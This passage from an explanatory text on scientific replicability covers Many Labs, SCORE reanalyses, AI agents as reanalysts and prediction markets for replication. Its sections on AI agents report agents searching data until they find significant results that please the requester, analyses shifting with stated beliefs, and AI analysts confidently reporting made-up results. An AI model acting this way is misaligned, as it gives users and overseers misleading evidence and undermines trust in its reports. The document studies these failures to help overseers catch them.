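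Experts had little success predicting the conditions under which an effect would be stronger. The original authors or other experts made such predictions for 12 of the effects in Many Labs 2. The data supported one prediction and gave weak or partial support to two more. Researchers were much better at predicting whether an effect would appear at all. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) reports that their bets were right for 18 of 24 findings.

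Searching for moderators after a failed replication is riskier still. An experiment that varies three factors allows seven significance tests, counting the combinations of factors. Klein and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one significant result is about 30% even if there are no real effects. A researcher who finds one may then believe more strongly in the original effect, because the result seems to show when it occurs.

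*Many Labs 3* found little sign that the time of semester changed any of the effects, although students' mood, stress and data quality varied slightly. This is a weak test because only three of the ten effects clearly appeared, and timing can't easily strengthen an effect that doesn't exist.

*Many Labs 5* tested the objection that Gilbert and colleagues raised against the 2015 psychology replications. It selected ten of those replications whose plans the original authors had questioned beforehand. Only one of the ten had reached significance. The organisers revised the protocols, had experts formally review them, and ran both the old and new versions in several laboratories.

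| Version of the study | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| 2015 replications | 0.11 |
| 2015 protocols, run again | 0.04 |
| Protocols revised after expert review | 0.05 |

The revisions made almost no difference. When Ebersole and colleagues pooled all the evidence, including the original studies, the effects were on average 78% smaller than first reported. Ten findings are a small sample, but the objection should have been most likely to hold for these ten.

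In *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, Goldberg and van der Linden dispute the conclusion of Many Labs 2, arguing that the variation it found does have implications for failed replications and statistical power. They have a point about small effects. Suppose that 1,400 people in a randomly chosen company take part in a replication of the workshop study. If the average effect is 0.30 and τ is 0.15, the replication has about an 89% chance of reaching significance, compared with almost 100% if the effect were the same everywhere. If the average effect is only 0.15, the same τ lowers the chance from 80% to 61%, and the true effect is zero or reversed in about one company in six.

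So variation between laboratories probably causes some failed replications, especially when the true effect is small. But in Many Labs 2, 21 of the 28 effects were smaller than in the original studies, and the median fell from 0.60 to 0.15 standard deviations. The cancer project showed the same one-sided shrinkage, which counted against this explanation there too.

### The retracted study of best practices

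If weak methods caused much of the problem, better ones should improve replication rates. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, a 2023 paper by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, seemed to show this. Four laboratories each contributed four new findings, using large samples, analysis plans written beforehand and open materials, then tried to replicate one another's work. The paper reported that 86% of the replication attempts succeeded. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect was on average 97% as large as in the original.

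*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The authors had stated that they planned all the analyses in advance, but they had not preregistered the ones behind the headline claim. According to the retraction notice, they had also chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data and misstated what the project had set out to test. It was originally meant to test whether effects decline when researchers repeat the experiments.

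There are good statistical reasons to expect large samples and advance planning to help, and the retraction does not show otherwise. But the 86% figure is not reliable evidence of how much they help. Even without the undisclosed changes, the project could not have shown that these practices caused the high rate, because it had no comparison group of studies run without them. Judging papers by their stated methods can also mislead. This paper's authors included prominent advocates of preregistration, and reviewers still accepted an incorrect statement about what had been preregistered.

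### What identical protocols cannot show

Using the same protocol at every site makes their results directly comparable, but every site then shares the protocol's flaws. If a photograph no longer provokes the reaction it did ten years earlier, all 36 laboratories will fail to find the effect and τ will be close to zero. The sites also collect their data at about the same time, so their results can't show whether an effect existed in the past and has since disappeared. Klein and colleagues accept that a failure to replicate may apply only to the procedure they tested.

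The range of procedures and people was limited too. The organisers favoured short, simple tasks that participants could do in a web browser. Many of the samples came from universities, and most of the countries in the first project were relatively Western, rich and democratic. Many Labs 2 sampled more widely, but its main cultural comparison split the world into two groups. Low heterogeneity across these samples is weak evidence about how much results would vary for, say, a three-month training course for factory workers.

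A *conceptual replication* tests the same idea with a different procedure or measure. The workshop might become an online course, or researchers might record whom people choose as teammates instead of using a questionnaire. Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) notes that most meta-analyses combine conceptual replications, whose true effects probably differ, but that people interpreting the results often look only at the average. A positive average can hide the fact that some procedures work and others do nothing.

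Close and conceptual replications therefore test different things. Forty-five faithful repetitions of one of the competition experiments could agree closely and still provide little evidence about competition in general. If a conceptual replication fails, researchers can't tell from that alone whether the original finding was false or the new procedure was a poor test of the same idea. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* describes calling a study a replication as a theoretical commitment, because doing so assumes that the two studies test the same claim.

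### Claims need a stated range

"The workshop reduces prejudice" could mean that it works on average, that it works in nearly every company, or that it will work in one particular company. With an average effect of 0.05 and a τ of 0.15, the first claim is true, the second is false, and the third depends on the company. Two careful reviewers could disagree about the paper only because they interpreted the claim differently.

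A better claim would include its range: "In offices with 100 to 1,000 employees, this workshop lowers scores on this questionnaire by 0 to 12 points a month later." A reduction of 1 point at one company would not contradict this claim, but it would be wrong if true effects in many such companies often fell outside the range. Likewise, researchers who claim that a method makes AI models more honest should specify which models, kinds of prompts and honesty evaluations the claim covers. Changing the evaluation is closer to changing the experimental design than to changing the laboratory, so the figures for variation between designs are probably the more relevant warning.

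Authors should state the range before anyone tests the claim. Otherwise they can exclude each failed replication by narrowing the range afterwards, as in the hidden-moderator defence. An overseer should also be wary of a range that rests only on theory, because the experts predicted moderators poorly in Many Labs 2.

A study in a single setting cannot estimate τ, however large it is. This affects how an overseer should spend a limited replication budget. Suppose the overseer can afford to test the workshop on 1,400 people and wants to predict its effect in some other company. If τ is 3 points and all 1,400 people work for one company, the prediction will typically be off by about 4.4 points. If the overseer instead tests 200 people in each of seven companies and averages the results, the typical error falls to about 3.4 points. The seven results also give a first, rough estimate of τ.

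## How much results vary between analysts, human and AI

Two analysts can get different results from the same data because they analyze it differently. Researchers measure this variation with *many-analysts* studies. They give the same dataset and question to independent teams, let each team choose its own analysis, and compare the answers.

In the best-known example, 29 teams tested whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). In another study, 73 teams testing a hypothesis about immigration and support for the welfare state disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Teams in a brain-imaging study, who had to answer yes or no on each hypothesis, also reached conflicting conclusions.

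*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a finance project in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses about how well a market works. The spread between the teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty that a single team would report. Readers of an ordinary paper see only the statistical uncertainty.

As with the two reanalyses of the workshop in the first section, none of the teams is necessarily wrong. Sometimes they also answer slightly different questions, for example when one team reports a difference in risk and another reports an odds ratio.

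These early studies don't show how much analysts disagree about a typical paper, because each covered only one or a few questions. When Holzmeister and colleagues looked for social science studies that reported comparable effect sizes for every analyst, they found three, covering five hypotheses.

### A hundred papers, at least five analysts each

SCORE filled much of this gap. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) reports reanalyses of a stratified random sample of 100 studies. At least five analysts independently tested one claim from each study using the original data, and peers judged whether each reanalysis was statistically appropriate.

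Aczel and colleagues counted a reanalysis as close if its effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, which is 1 point on the workshop's prejudice scale. For the workshop's 6-point result, a close reanalysis would give between 5 and 7 points. Only 34% of the reanalyses were that close, and 57% were within a tolerance four times as wide (2 to 10 points for the workshop).

Conclusions were more stable. Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Analysts of ordinary published claims often disagree about the size of an effect and sometimes about whether the evidence is good enough, but rarely about the effect's direction. The immigration study, in which analysts did disagree about direction, seems to be unusual.

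The 74% may be somewhat flattering. The analysts could read the original paper, so some may have leaned towards its answer.

### Recovering the published numbers

Reproducing a result should be easier than testing its robustness, because the analyst only has to repeat the original analysis, but the data are usually missing. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 SCORE papers and could get them from the authors for only 24%. In the accepted manuscript, availability was 54% in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

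The team assessed 143 papers, including some whose datasets it had to rebuild from public sources such as a census. It called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the published value (or within 0.05 for p-values). 54% of the papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately.

| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately |
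|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 77% | 91% |
| The authors' data only | about 43% | about 73% |
| Public sources from which to rebuild the data | 11% | 38% |

(The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones.)

Many of the failures probably reflect poor documentation rather than false findings. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) had found the same problem in 25 psychology articles with open data. The researchers could reproduce the target numbers in only nine articles without the original authors' help, mostly because the articles described their analyses unclearly. The remaining errors did not appear to affect the articles' conclusions.

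Miske and colleagues confirmed the numbers, at least approximately, in about 105 of the 600 papers in the sample, or 18%. An overseer of AI research can do much better by refusing any claim submitted without its data and code.

### AI agents as reanalysts

SCORE needed about 500 analysts for its 100 robustness checks. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) gave the same kind of work to an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code. For each of 180 SCORE papers, the agent (Claude Opus 4.7) received the claim, the paper and the data, but not the original code. It had to choose one reasonable analysis and carry it out. The researchers ran the agent five times on each paper, averaged the effects and took the majority conclusion.

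The agent produced no usable effect size for 11 papers. For the other 169, it reached the original conclusion in 80% and came within 0.05 of the original effect in 24%. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, did slightly better. Aczel's analysts had already worked on 82 of these papers, so the human and AI results can be compared directly.

| Who reanalysed | Within 0.05 of the original | Within 0.20 | Same conclusion |
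|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent, 169 papers | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| AI agent, 82 shared papers | 40% | 65% | 95% |
| Human analysts, 82 shared papers | 28% | 66% | 83% |

The agent did worse on the full set partly because the original data for some papers were unavailable, so it received data from a replication instead. For those papers, a mismatch may come from the new sample rather than the analysis.

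Every claim in the study was a conclusion the original authors had reached, so an agent that answered "supported" every time, without opening the data, would have scored 100%. The 95% is therefore not evidence of better checking than the humans' 83%. To measure how well an agent checks claims, a test also has to include claims that should be rejected.

The agent's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the original ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts' averages, which suggests that the papers may have influenced its analyses. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have kept the agent closer to the original analysis, while the human analysts were free to try their own. But the agent did about as well when it saw only the abstract, so it can't simply have been copying the methods section. Some of the papers may also have been in its training data. A memorisation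 test found no sign that this affected the results, though the researchers accept that subtler effects are possible.

### Agents that attempt replications

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 SCORE claims that human teams had already tested on new data, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. An agent had to extract the details of the study, search for suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim replicated. After the search, the researchers supplied the replication data so that a failed search would not ruin the later steps. In the main test, they also supplied the human team's code.

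The best agent, built on GPT-5, agreed with the human team on 30 of the 39 claims (77%). Always answering "replicated" would have matched the team on 51%. With so few claims, the agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. The weaker models scored between 49% and 67%. All of them date from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably do better.

The agents made these errors even though they already had the data and the code. Translating code into another programming language sometimes changed the numbers, and an analysis could run without crashing and still lead to the wrong verdict. GPT-5 agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write the code itself.

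Finding new data was much harder. GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources in 63% of the 19 cases that tested this, and all of them in only 16%. For the experimental claims, there was no existing data to find, because someone had to recruit participants and run the experiment. Better search won't change that, so the cost of replication will fall much less than the cost of reanalysis.

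### Many agents, one dataset

If agents are inexpensive, an overseer can run a many-analysts study with them. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one investment fund and asked them to test six hypotheses, as in the finance project. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, whereas the human project had used about 27 years of work.

The agents also disagreed, usually because of one or two choices. When asked how trading volume had changed, those that measured it in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both can be true, because dollar volume can rise while fewer shares change hands if the price goes up. Much of the apparent disagreement about facts is about what the question means, and an overseer can remove it by asking a more precise question.

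Precise questions don't remove all the variation between analysts. Bertran and colleagues told their AI analysts exactly which quantity to estimate, but across almost 5,000 runs on three datasets, the analysts still often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) traces some differences between AI analyses to how the code broke ties when it sorted the records, a detail that nobody would report.

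The choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents built on Claude Sonnet used one family of statistics, and all 50 built on Claude Opus used another. Of 35 agents built on OpenAI models, 34 measured volume in shares, so their answers varied much less than the Claude agents' answers. Anyone who saw only those 35 might have taken the narrow spread as a sign of accuracy. None of the 150 Claude analyses used a method that 58% of the human teams had used, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it.

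Written reviews from other AI agents barely changed the spread in the agents' results. When Gao and Xiao then showed each agent the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% within some groups, but much of this was imitation. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

### Agents that look for a result

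These agents all tried to answer the question, but an agent may instead try to please the person who asks it. For *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four leading agents for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single planned test. An analyst would get a significant result about that often by running 15 to 76 independent tests and keeping the best one.

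A significant result from such an agent is very weak evidence. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 claims are true. If the agent searched equally hard for support for each claim, it would find a significant result for at least 432 of the 800 false ones. Even if it also found one for all 200 true claims, at most 32% of its significant results would be correct, compared with 74% when each claim got a single planned test.

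Milder pressure has less predictable effects. Bertran and colleagues gave instructions that ranged from sceptical to openly encouraging a search for support, and the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Most of the rise came from telling the analyst to search for support. Telling the analyst only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, and Holtdirk and colleagues also found little effect when they asked for a supportive or a critical reading.

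*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a much stronger effect from beliefs alone. The researchers told some agents that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it, then asked both groups to analyse the immigration study's data rigorously. The two groups reached opposing conclusions, and the gap between them was 72% as large as that between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

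The procedures probably explain the difference between these studies. A belief seems to do little harm until the analyst has many results to choose from. Holtdirk's agents had to commit to one analysis, whereas Miao's fitted 100 models over ten rounds, saw every result and then picked one to report. The results of Miao's two groups were almost identical in the first round but diverged as the search went on, and the final choice widened the gap.

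Reviewers had trouble seeing anything wrong. Across four such questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and 78% of a smaller sample won approval from a majority of human experts. The reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, about what a journal article gives its readers. Bertran's AI auditor, which could read the full record of each run, rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to search for support and about 22% of the others. The instructions in that study were cruder, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but together the results suggest that an overseer should ask for the complete record, not just the report.

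Because agents are programs, an overseer can also rerun them. Gunsilius and colleagues replay an agent on many random subsamples of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis. They then divide how often it picks that analysis when the result looks favourable by how often it picks it overall. A ratio of 1 means the results did not influence the choice. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the p-value by the ratio corrects for the selection. With a ratio of 2.4, close to what they found for one agent on the immigration data, the workshop's p-value would rise from 0.035 to 0.084. In simulations, the method brought the false alarm rate back to nearly 5%. It can't correct for a person who keeps rewording the request until the agent returns a result they like.

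### What agreement is worth

A result that can be recovered from the data may not be robust, let alone correct. Gao and Xiao's work on ten published papers shows how large the gap between recoverability and robustness can be. For each paper, one agent listed the reasonable alternatives at each step of the analysis, a second removed the invalid ones and set the significance test in advance, a third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the code.

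The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers. But the share of valid analyses that gave a significant effect in the published direction ranged from 78%, for one of two outcomes in one paper, to zero in two other papers. The share was usually higher when analyses only had to match the published direction, whether or not the effect was significant. Five papers reported that a result was robust in some respect, but their own data did not support this.

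These shares aren't probabilities that the findings are true. They count near-identical analyses separately, the agents often applied a stricter test than the original one, and the ten papers were not a random sample. A finding supported by only 10% of the analyses could still be right if those analyses are the best ones.

Agreement among many analysts is stronger evidence than a single match, but only to the extent that they could have disagreed. If fifty copies of Claude Opus all choose the same statistic, that is little more evidence for the choice than one copy choosing it, for reasons given in a later section. Using models from several companies helps, as long as they don't share habits. The human analysts in SCORE may have shared some too, since many had presumably learned the same methods from similar textbooks.

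### What cheap reanalysis changes

Gao and Xiao's checks cost between $28 and $96 per paper, with a median of $56. The overseer in the first section, who had 1,000 claims and enough money for 20 replications, could check all 1,000 this way for about $56,000 if the data came with them. The checks would expose typing errors, numbers that can't be reproduced from the data, and conclusions that depend on one debatable choice. The overseer could then save the replications for claims that pass.

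Running many analyses would also give a more accurate picture of the uncertainty. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed AI review. The middle 95% of their estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Of the human teams' reported results, 13.5% lay in the outer 5% of the AI agents' distribution.

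But all these analyses start from the same data file, so they can't correct errors made before it was created. A questionnaire that fails to measure prejudice would mislead people who reanalyze the data, as well as people who repeat the study. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, make the same point about research that uses language models to label texts, where a measure can be perfectly stable from one run to the next and still be biased.

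Confounding is just as hard to remove. If the workshop had been voluntary and the more tolerant employees had signed up, analysts might all agree on a 6-point effect that the workshop did not cause.

Invented data are the worst case. Bertran and colleagues found in pilot runs that some AI analysts confidently reported made-up results, which rerunning the code on the real data would catch. But if a system made up the 200 questionnaires themselves, the code would run and the numbers would match exactly. The effect could also appear in every reasonable analysis, because the system could invent data that showed it clearly. To discover the fraud, the overseer might have to call the company and ask whether the workshop took place.

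## How well people forecast replications

An overseer who has 1,000 claims and can pay for 20 replications needs another way to judge the remaining 980. Reanalysis can't show whether new data would give the same answer, but people might be able to guess. In several tests, scientists forecast replication results before they came out and were right about 70% of the time. Someone who gives the same answer for every study can often score 60%, so this is only a modest improvement.

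### How a replication market works

Suppose another team is about to repeat the workshop study and will count the replication as a success if it finds a significant reduction in prejudice. The organisers of a replication market offer shares that each pay 1 token if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks success has a 70% chance values a share at 0.70 tokens, and so expects to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. Purchases raise the price and sales lower it, and the organisers read the final price as the traders' joint estimate of the chance of success.

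A market on one study may have only a few dozen traders, so a buyer could wait days for a seller. Most replication markets therefore use an *automated market maker*, a program that quotes a price at all times and takes the other side of every trade. The usual version sets the price with a logarithmic rule:

price = e<sup>s/b</sup> / (e<sup>s/b</sup> + 1)

Here s is the number of shares that traders have bought minus the number they have sold. The liquidity b determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

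Before anyone trades, s is zero and the price is 0.50. If b is 100 and someone buys 50 shares, the price rises to 0.62. It climbs gradually during the purchase, so the buyer pays less than 0.62 per share on average. The total cost is the increase in b × ln(e<sup>s/b</sup> + 1), which goes from 69.3 to 97.4, or about 28 tokens. If the workshop study replicates, the buyer receives 50 tokens, a profit of 22. If it doesn't, the buyer loses the 28. If b were 10, the same purchase would push the price to 0.99, so one trader could determine the forecast.

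The price in a prediction market is only roughly a probability, because traders have limited tokens and a cautious trader may stop buying before the price reaches their own estimate.

### Surveys and structured groups

A survey is simpler than a prediction market because nobody has to build a trading platform. Each participant states the probability that each study will replicate, and the organisers average the answers, but participants don't learn from one another.

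The repliCATS project, one of the two teams that collected human forecasts for SCORE, uses a structured discussion called the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each member of a small group reads the paper and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the probability that the claim will replicate, along with reasons. The members then see one another's estimates and reasons and discuss them, but they don't have to agree. Afterward, each member privately gives a second set of estimates, and a formula combines these into one forecast.

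The IDEA protocol produces written reasons as well as estimates, and an overseer can read them, whereas a market produces only a price. The project's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes these reasons for 4,000 claims, along with forecasts from 38 formulas for combining the estimates. With so many formulas and so few known outcomes, at least one formula is bound to look accurate by chance.

### The first 103 findings

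Gordon and colleagues pooled the forecasts that accompanied four of the replication projects described earlier. Participants, mostly academics, answered a survey and then traded in prediction markets for about two weeks. A forecast counted as correct if the final market price, or the average survey answer, was on the right side of 50%.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Markets correct | Surveys correct | Same answer every time |
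|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The last column shows the score from forecasting the more common outcome, success or failure, for every finding in the row. The economics forecasts were no better than this baseline, and the psychology survey was slightly worse. In the *Nature* and *Science* project, both methods were 24 points better.

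Accuracy also varied within the psychology project, which held one market in 2012 and another in 2014. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* reports that the first market was right on 20 of 22 studies and the second on only 10 of 19, about the same as chance. Some of this difference is probably luck, but the difference still means that high accuracy in one market is weak evidence about the next.

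The markets' overall lead over the surveys, 73% to 66%, could easily be due to chance. Market prices had a smaller average error, 0.38 compared with 0.42 for the surveys, largely because averaging pulls survey forecasts towards the middle. When Gordon and colleagues instead used the share of participants who thought the study would replicate, the survey's error fell to 0.39. A survey can therefore be nearly as accurate as a market if its answers are combined in a better way. An overseer who does run a market can keep it short, since about 65% of the improvement in prices came in the first hour of trading.

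Like Ana in the first section, the participants ranked the findings fairly well but expected too many to replicate. Market prices averaged 14 percentage points above the actual replication rate, and survey answers averaged 12 points above it. Subtracting 14 points from every market price would not reliably correct this, because the gap ranged from 1 point in the *Nature* and *Science* project to 19 points in Many Labs 2.

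Pessimistic forecasts were much more reliable than optimistic ones. Of the 31 findings with prices below 50%, 28 (90%) failed to replicate, while only 47 of the 72 with higher prices (65%) replicated. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) argues that reliable forecasts of success would be more useful, because they could save the cost of a replication. Forecasters' general optimism probably explains part of the pattern, since a finding had to look very doubtful before its price fell below 50%. Some of the failed replications may also have missed true effects.

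These counts allow a rough estimate of how much a forecast changes the odds that a finding will replicate. Prices were above 50% for 94% of the findings that replicated and 47% of those that didn't, so an optimistic forecast doubles the odds and a pessimistic one divides them by about nine. If one claim in five would replicate, an optimistic forecast raises the chance from 20% to only 33%, while a pessimistic forecast lowers it to about 3%. Even if half would replicate, an optimistic forecast raises the chance to about 67%, below the 75% that the overseer in the first section needed before acting. Sorting claims at 50% therefore works well for discarding weak claims but poorly for approving strong ones. A very high price is better evidence than one just above 50%, but this calculation treats them alike.

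### Forecasting 3,000 papers

SCORE needed forecasts for 3,000 papers, most of which nobody would replicate. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project's other forecasting team collected them. Participants worked through the claims in monthly rounds, each with a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading. A later section covers the special methods needed to pay people for forecasts when most will never be checked against a result.

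Spreading traders over so many claims left little trading on each. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or about six trades per claim. The markets that Gordon and colleagues studied had averaged 76 trades each.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared both teams' forecasts with the results of 37 high-powered replications.

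| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Range of AUC | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Median accuracy | 73% | 68% |
| Range of accuracy | 68% to 76% | 59% to 78% |

The two methods, one based on trading and the other on discussion, had the same AUC, which measures how well forecasts rank successful replications above failed ones. The accuracy figures of 76% and 78% are the tops of their ranges, so they overstate how accurate the forecasts typically were.

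The scores are also imprecise. With only 37 outcomes, a measured accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 85%, so the five-point difference between the teams is weak evidence that one forecasts better than the other. Mody and colleagues had forecasts for 3,000 papers but could check only about one in 80.

Surprisingly, six trades per claim did as well as 76. One likely reason is that the organisers set each market's starting price from the original study's p-value instead of at 0.50, so the price contained useful information before anyone traded. A member of the team, commenting on the Replication Index article, wrote that in interim results the starting prices were doing as well as the traders, or better.

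### Letting prices choose the replications

Forecasts can also help researchers decide how to spend a replication budget. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, tested a *decision market*, in which the final prices determine which studies researchers replicate. The market covered 41 online experiments published in *PNAS* from 2015 to 2018. Each of the 162 traders received 100 tokens, worth $50, and the market maker used the formula above with b set to 100.

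The traders knew that the organisers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Only shares in replicated studies would pay out, so traders had a reason to ignore any study whose price was likely to end up in the middle. To prevent this, the organisers also picked two of the 17 middle studies by lottery, replicated them, and paid 8.5 tokens instead of 1 for each correct share. A middle study had a 2 in 17 chance of being picked, so a correct share in it was still worth 1 token on average.

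The replications had an average of 1,018 participants, 3.5 times as many as the originals.

| Group | Average forecast | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Lottery | – | 0 of 2 |

Prices at both extremes were about right, without the usual optimism. But the groups were small, and the true replication rate for studies like the top 12 could be anywhere from 52% to 98%. The market's Brier score was 0.188, compared with 0.202 for a survey of the same people and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Forecasting would probably have looked worse if the organisers had replicated all 41 studies, because traders were least certain about those with mid-range prices. Even with the focus on extremes, the correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.51, below the 0.67 or so that Holzmeister and colleagues had expected from earlier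 markets.

Which claims to replicate depends on what the replications are for. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest choosing claims with the lowest prices to find false ones, and claims with prices near 50% to learn as much as possible from each replication. An overseer who acts on claims above 75% should, among equally important claims, test those with a probability close to 75%, because those results are most likely to change the decision for the better. Testing a claim at 5% would probably only confirm the overseer's decision not to act on it.

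A ranking by price also applies only to the definition of success that traders bet on, which here was statistical significance. Holzmeister and colleagues checked whether each replication's effect fell within the prediction interval around the original effect. By that test, six of the 12 highest-priced studies failed, compared with three of the 12 lowest-priced. When the original study is precise, its replication is more likely to reach significance, but any shrinkage of the effect is also easier to detect. An overseer who cares about the size of an effect should ask forecasters to predict it.

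### Experts, beginners and harder questions

Two more recent sets of forecasts were less accurate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to forecast whether well-known findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate when students in Hong Kong repeated the studies. The market and the survey were each right for 18 of the 28 studies (64%), while predicting that every study would replicate would have been right for 57%. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24, so the survey was barely better than always giving a 50% chance.

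Eight of these 28 forecasts were unusually complicated, because success required a certain number of separate results to hold up. Chandrashekar and colleagues also point out that in most comparisons of markets and surveys, the survey comes first, and people who know they will soon trade on the same studies may take it more seriously. A survey without a market might therefore do worse than these figures suggest.

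Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts for 100 claims that had not yet been peer reviewed. Some groups of forecasters were American undergraduates, while others were mostly graduate students and working researchers, who scored nearly twice as high on a quiz about statistics and research methods. All the groups used the IDEA protocol. Of the 29 claims that received a high-powered replication, 19 replicated.

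| Forecast | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of beginners | 59% | 66% |
| Groups of experienced participants | 69% | 64% |
| Success every time | 66% | 66% |

Discussion made the beginners more accurate and the experienced groups slightly less accurate, but each change amounted to only one or two of the 29 claims. More importantly, after discussion, neither kind of group beat the simple strategy of always forecasting success. Before discussion, the experienced groups beat this strategy by only about one claim. Accuracy was almost unrelated to participants' quiz scores or their experience of research on research.

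This doesn't show that expertise is useless. The experienced participants knew more about methods, but few could have known much about topics as varied as Italian lockdown humour and the severity of COVID-19 among older Mexicans. Also, 13 of the replications used existing data, although participants had been asked about newly collected data. The experienced groups got 72% right with new data and 54% with existing data.

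A separate market on the same claims did no better. The starting prices, again based on p-values, were right on 76% of the 29 claims. After two weeks of trading, the final prices were right on 69%. The difference is only two claims, but it fits the interim results from the main SCORE market.

Marcoci and colleagues also review two earlier forecasting failures. In one project, researchers forecast the results of 22 tests of whether established theories would apply in a new context, and the forecasts from both the markets and the surveys were right only half the time. That is worrying for anyone who wants to apply a finding in a new setting, because doing so is closer to those tests than to an exact repetition. The second was the forecasting of preclinical cancer studies mentioned in the first section. Those experts had written about 90 papers each on average, but they were right only 30% of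 the time about whether a replication would reach significance. None of the five studies replicated, so all the wrong forecasts were too optimistic.

### What forecasters rely on

A plain description of a finding helps people a little in predicting whether it will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology made this prediction for 27 well-known findings. Those who saw only short descriptions were right 59% of the time, presumably because some findings sounded less plausible than others. Those who also learned how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time.

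In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues looked at the reasons that more expert forecasters gave. Five groups of five people judged 25 claims with the IDEA protocol and were right on 84%. More accurate participants mentioned the effect size and the reputation of the field more often and considered a wider range of reasons. The 84% is probably too high to expect elsewhere, since forecasts made with the same protocol were later 68% accurate in SCORE.

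The original p-value, which reflects both effect size and sample size, may be the most useful single clue to whether a finding will replicate. Among the 103 pooled findings, 74% of those with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Forecasting replication only for findings at or below that threshold would have been right for 74 findings, compared with 75 for the markets.

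A threshold in this region works for a statistical reason. A study with 50% power has an even chance of reaching significance when repeated with the same sample size. If journals publish only the significant results of such studies, half of the published p-values will be below 0.0084. Replication Index therefore treats 0.0084 as the point at which a replication becomes more likely to succeed than to fail. The workshop study's p-value of 0.035 is well above both thresholds, so either rule would predict a failed replication.

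The p-value rule also came closer than the markets to the overall replication rate. It forecast success for 48% of the findings, almost exactly the share that replicated, while the markets forecast success for 70%. But the rule did worse than the traders in the second psychology market, where it was right on only 42% of the studies and they were right on 53%.

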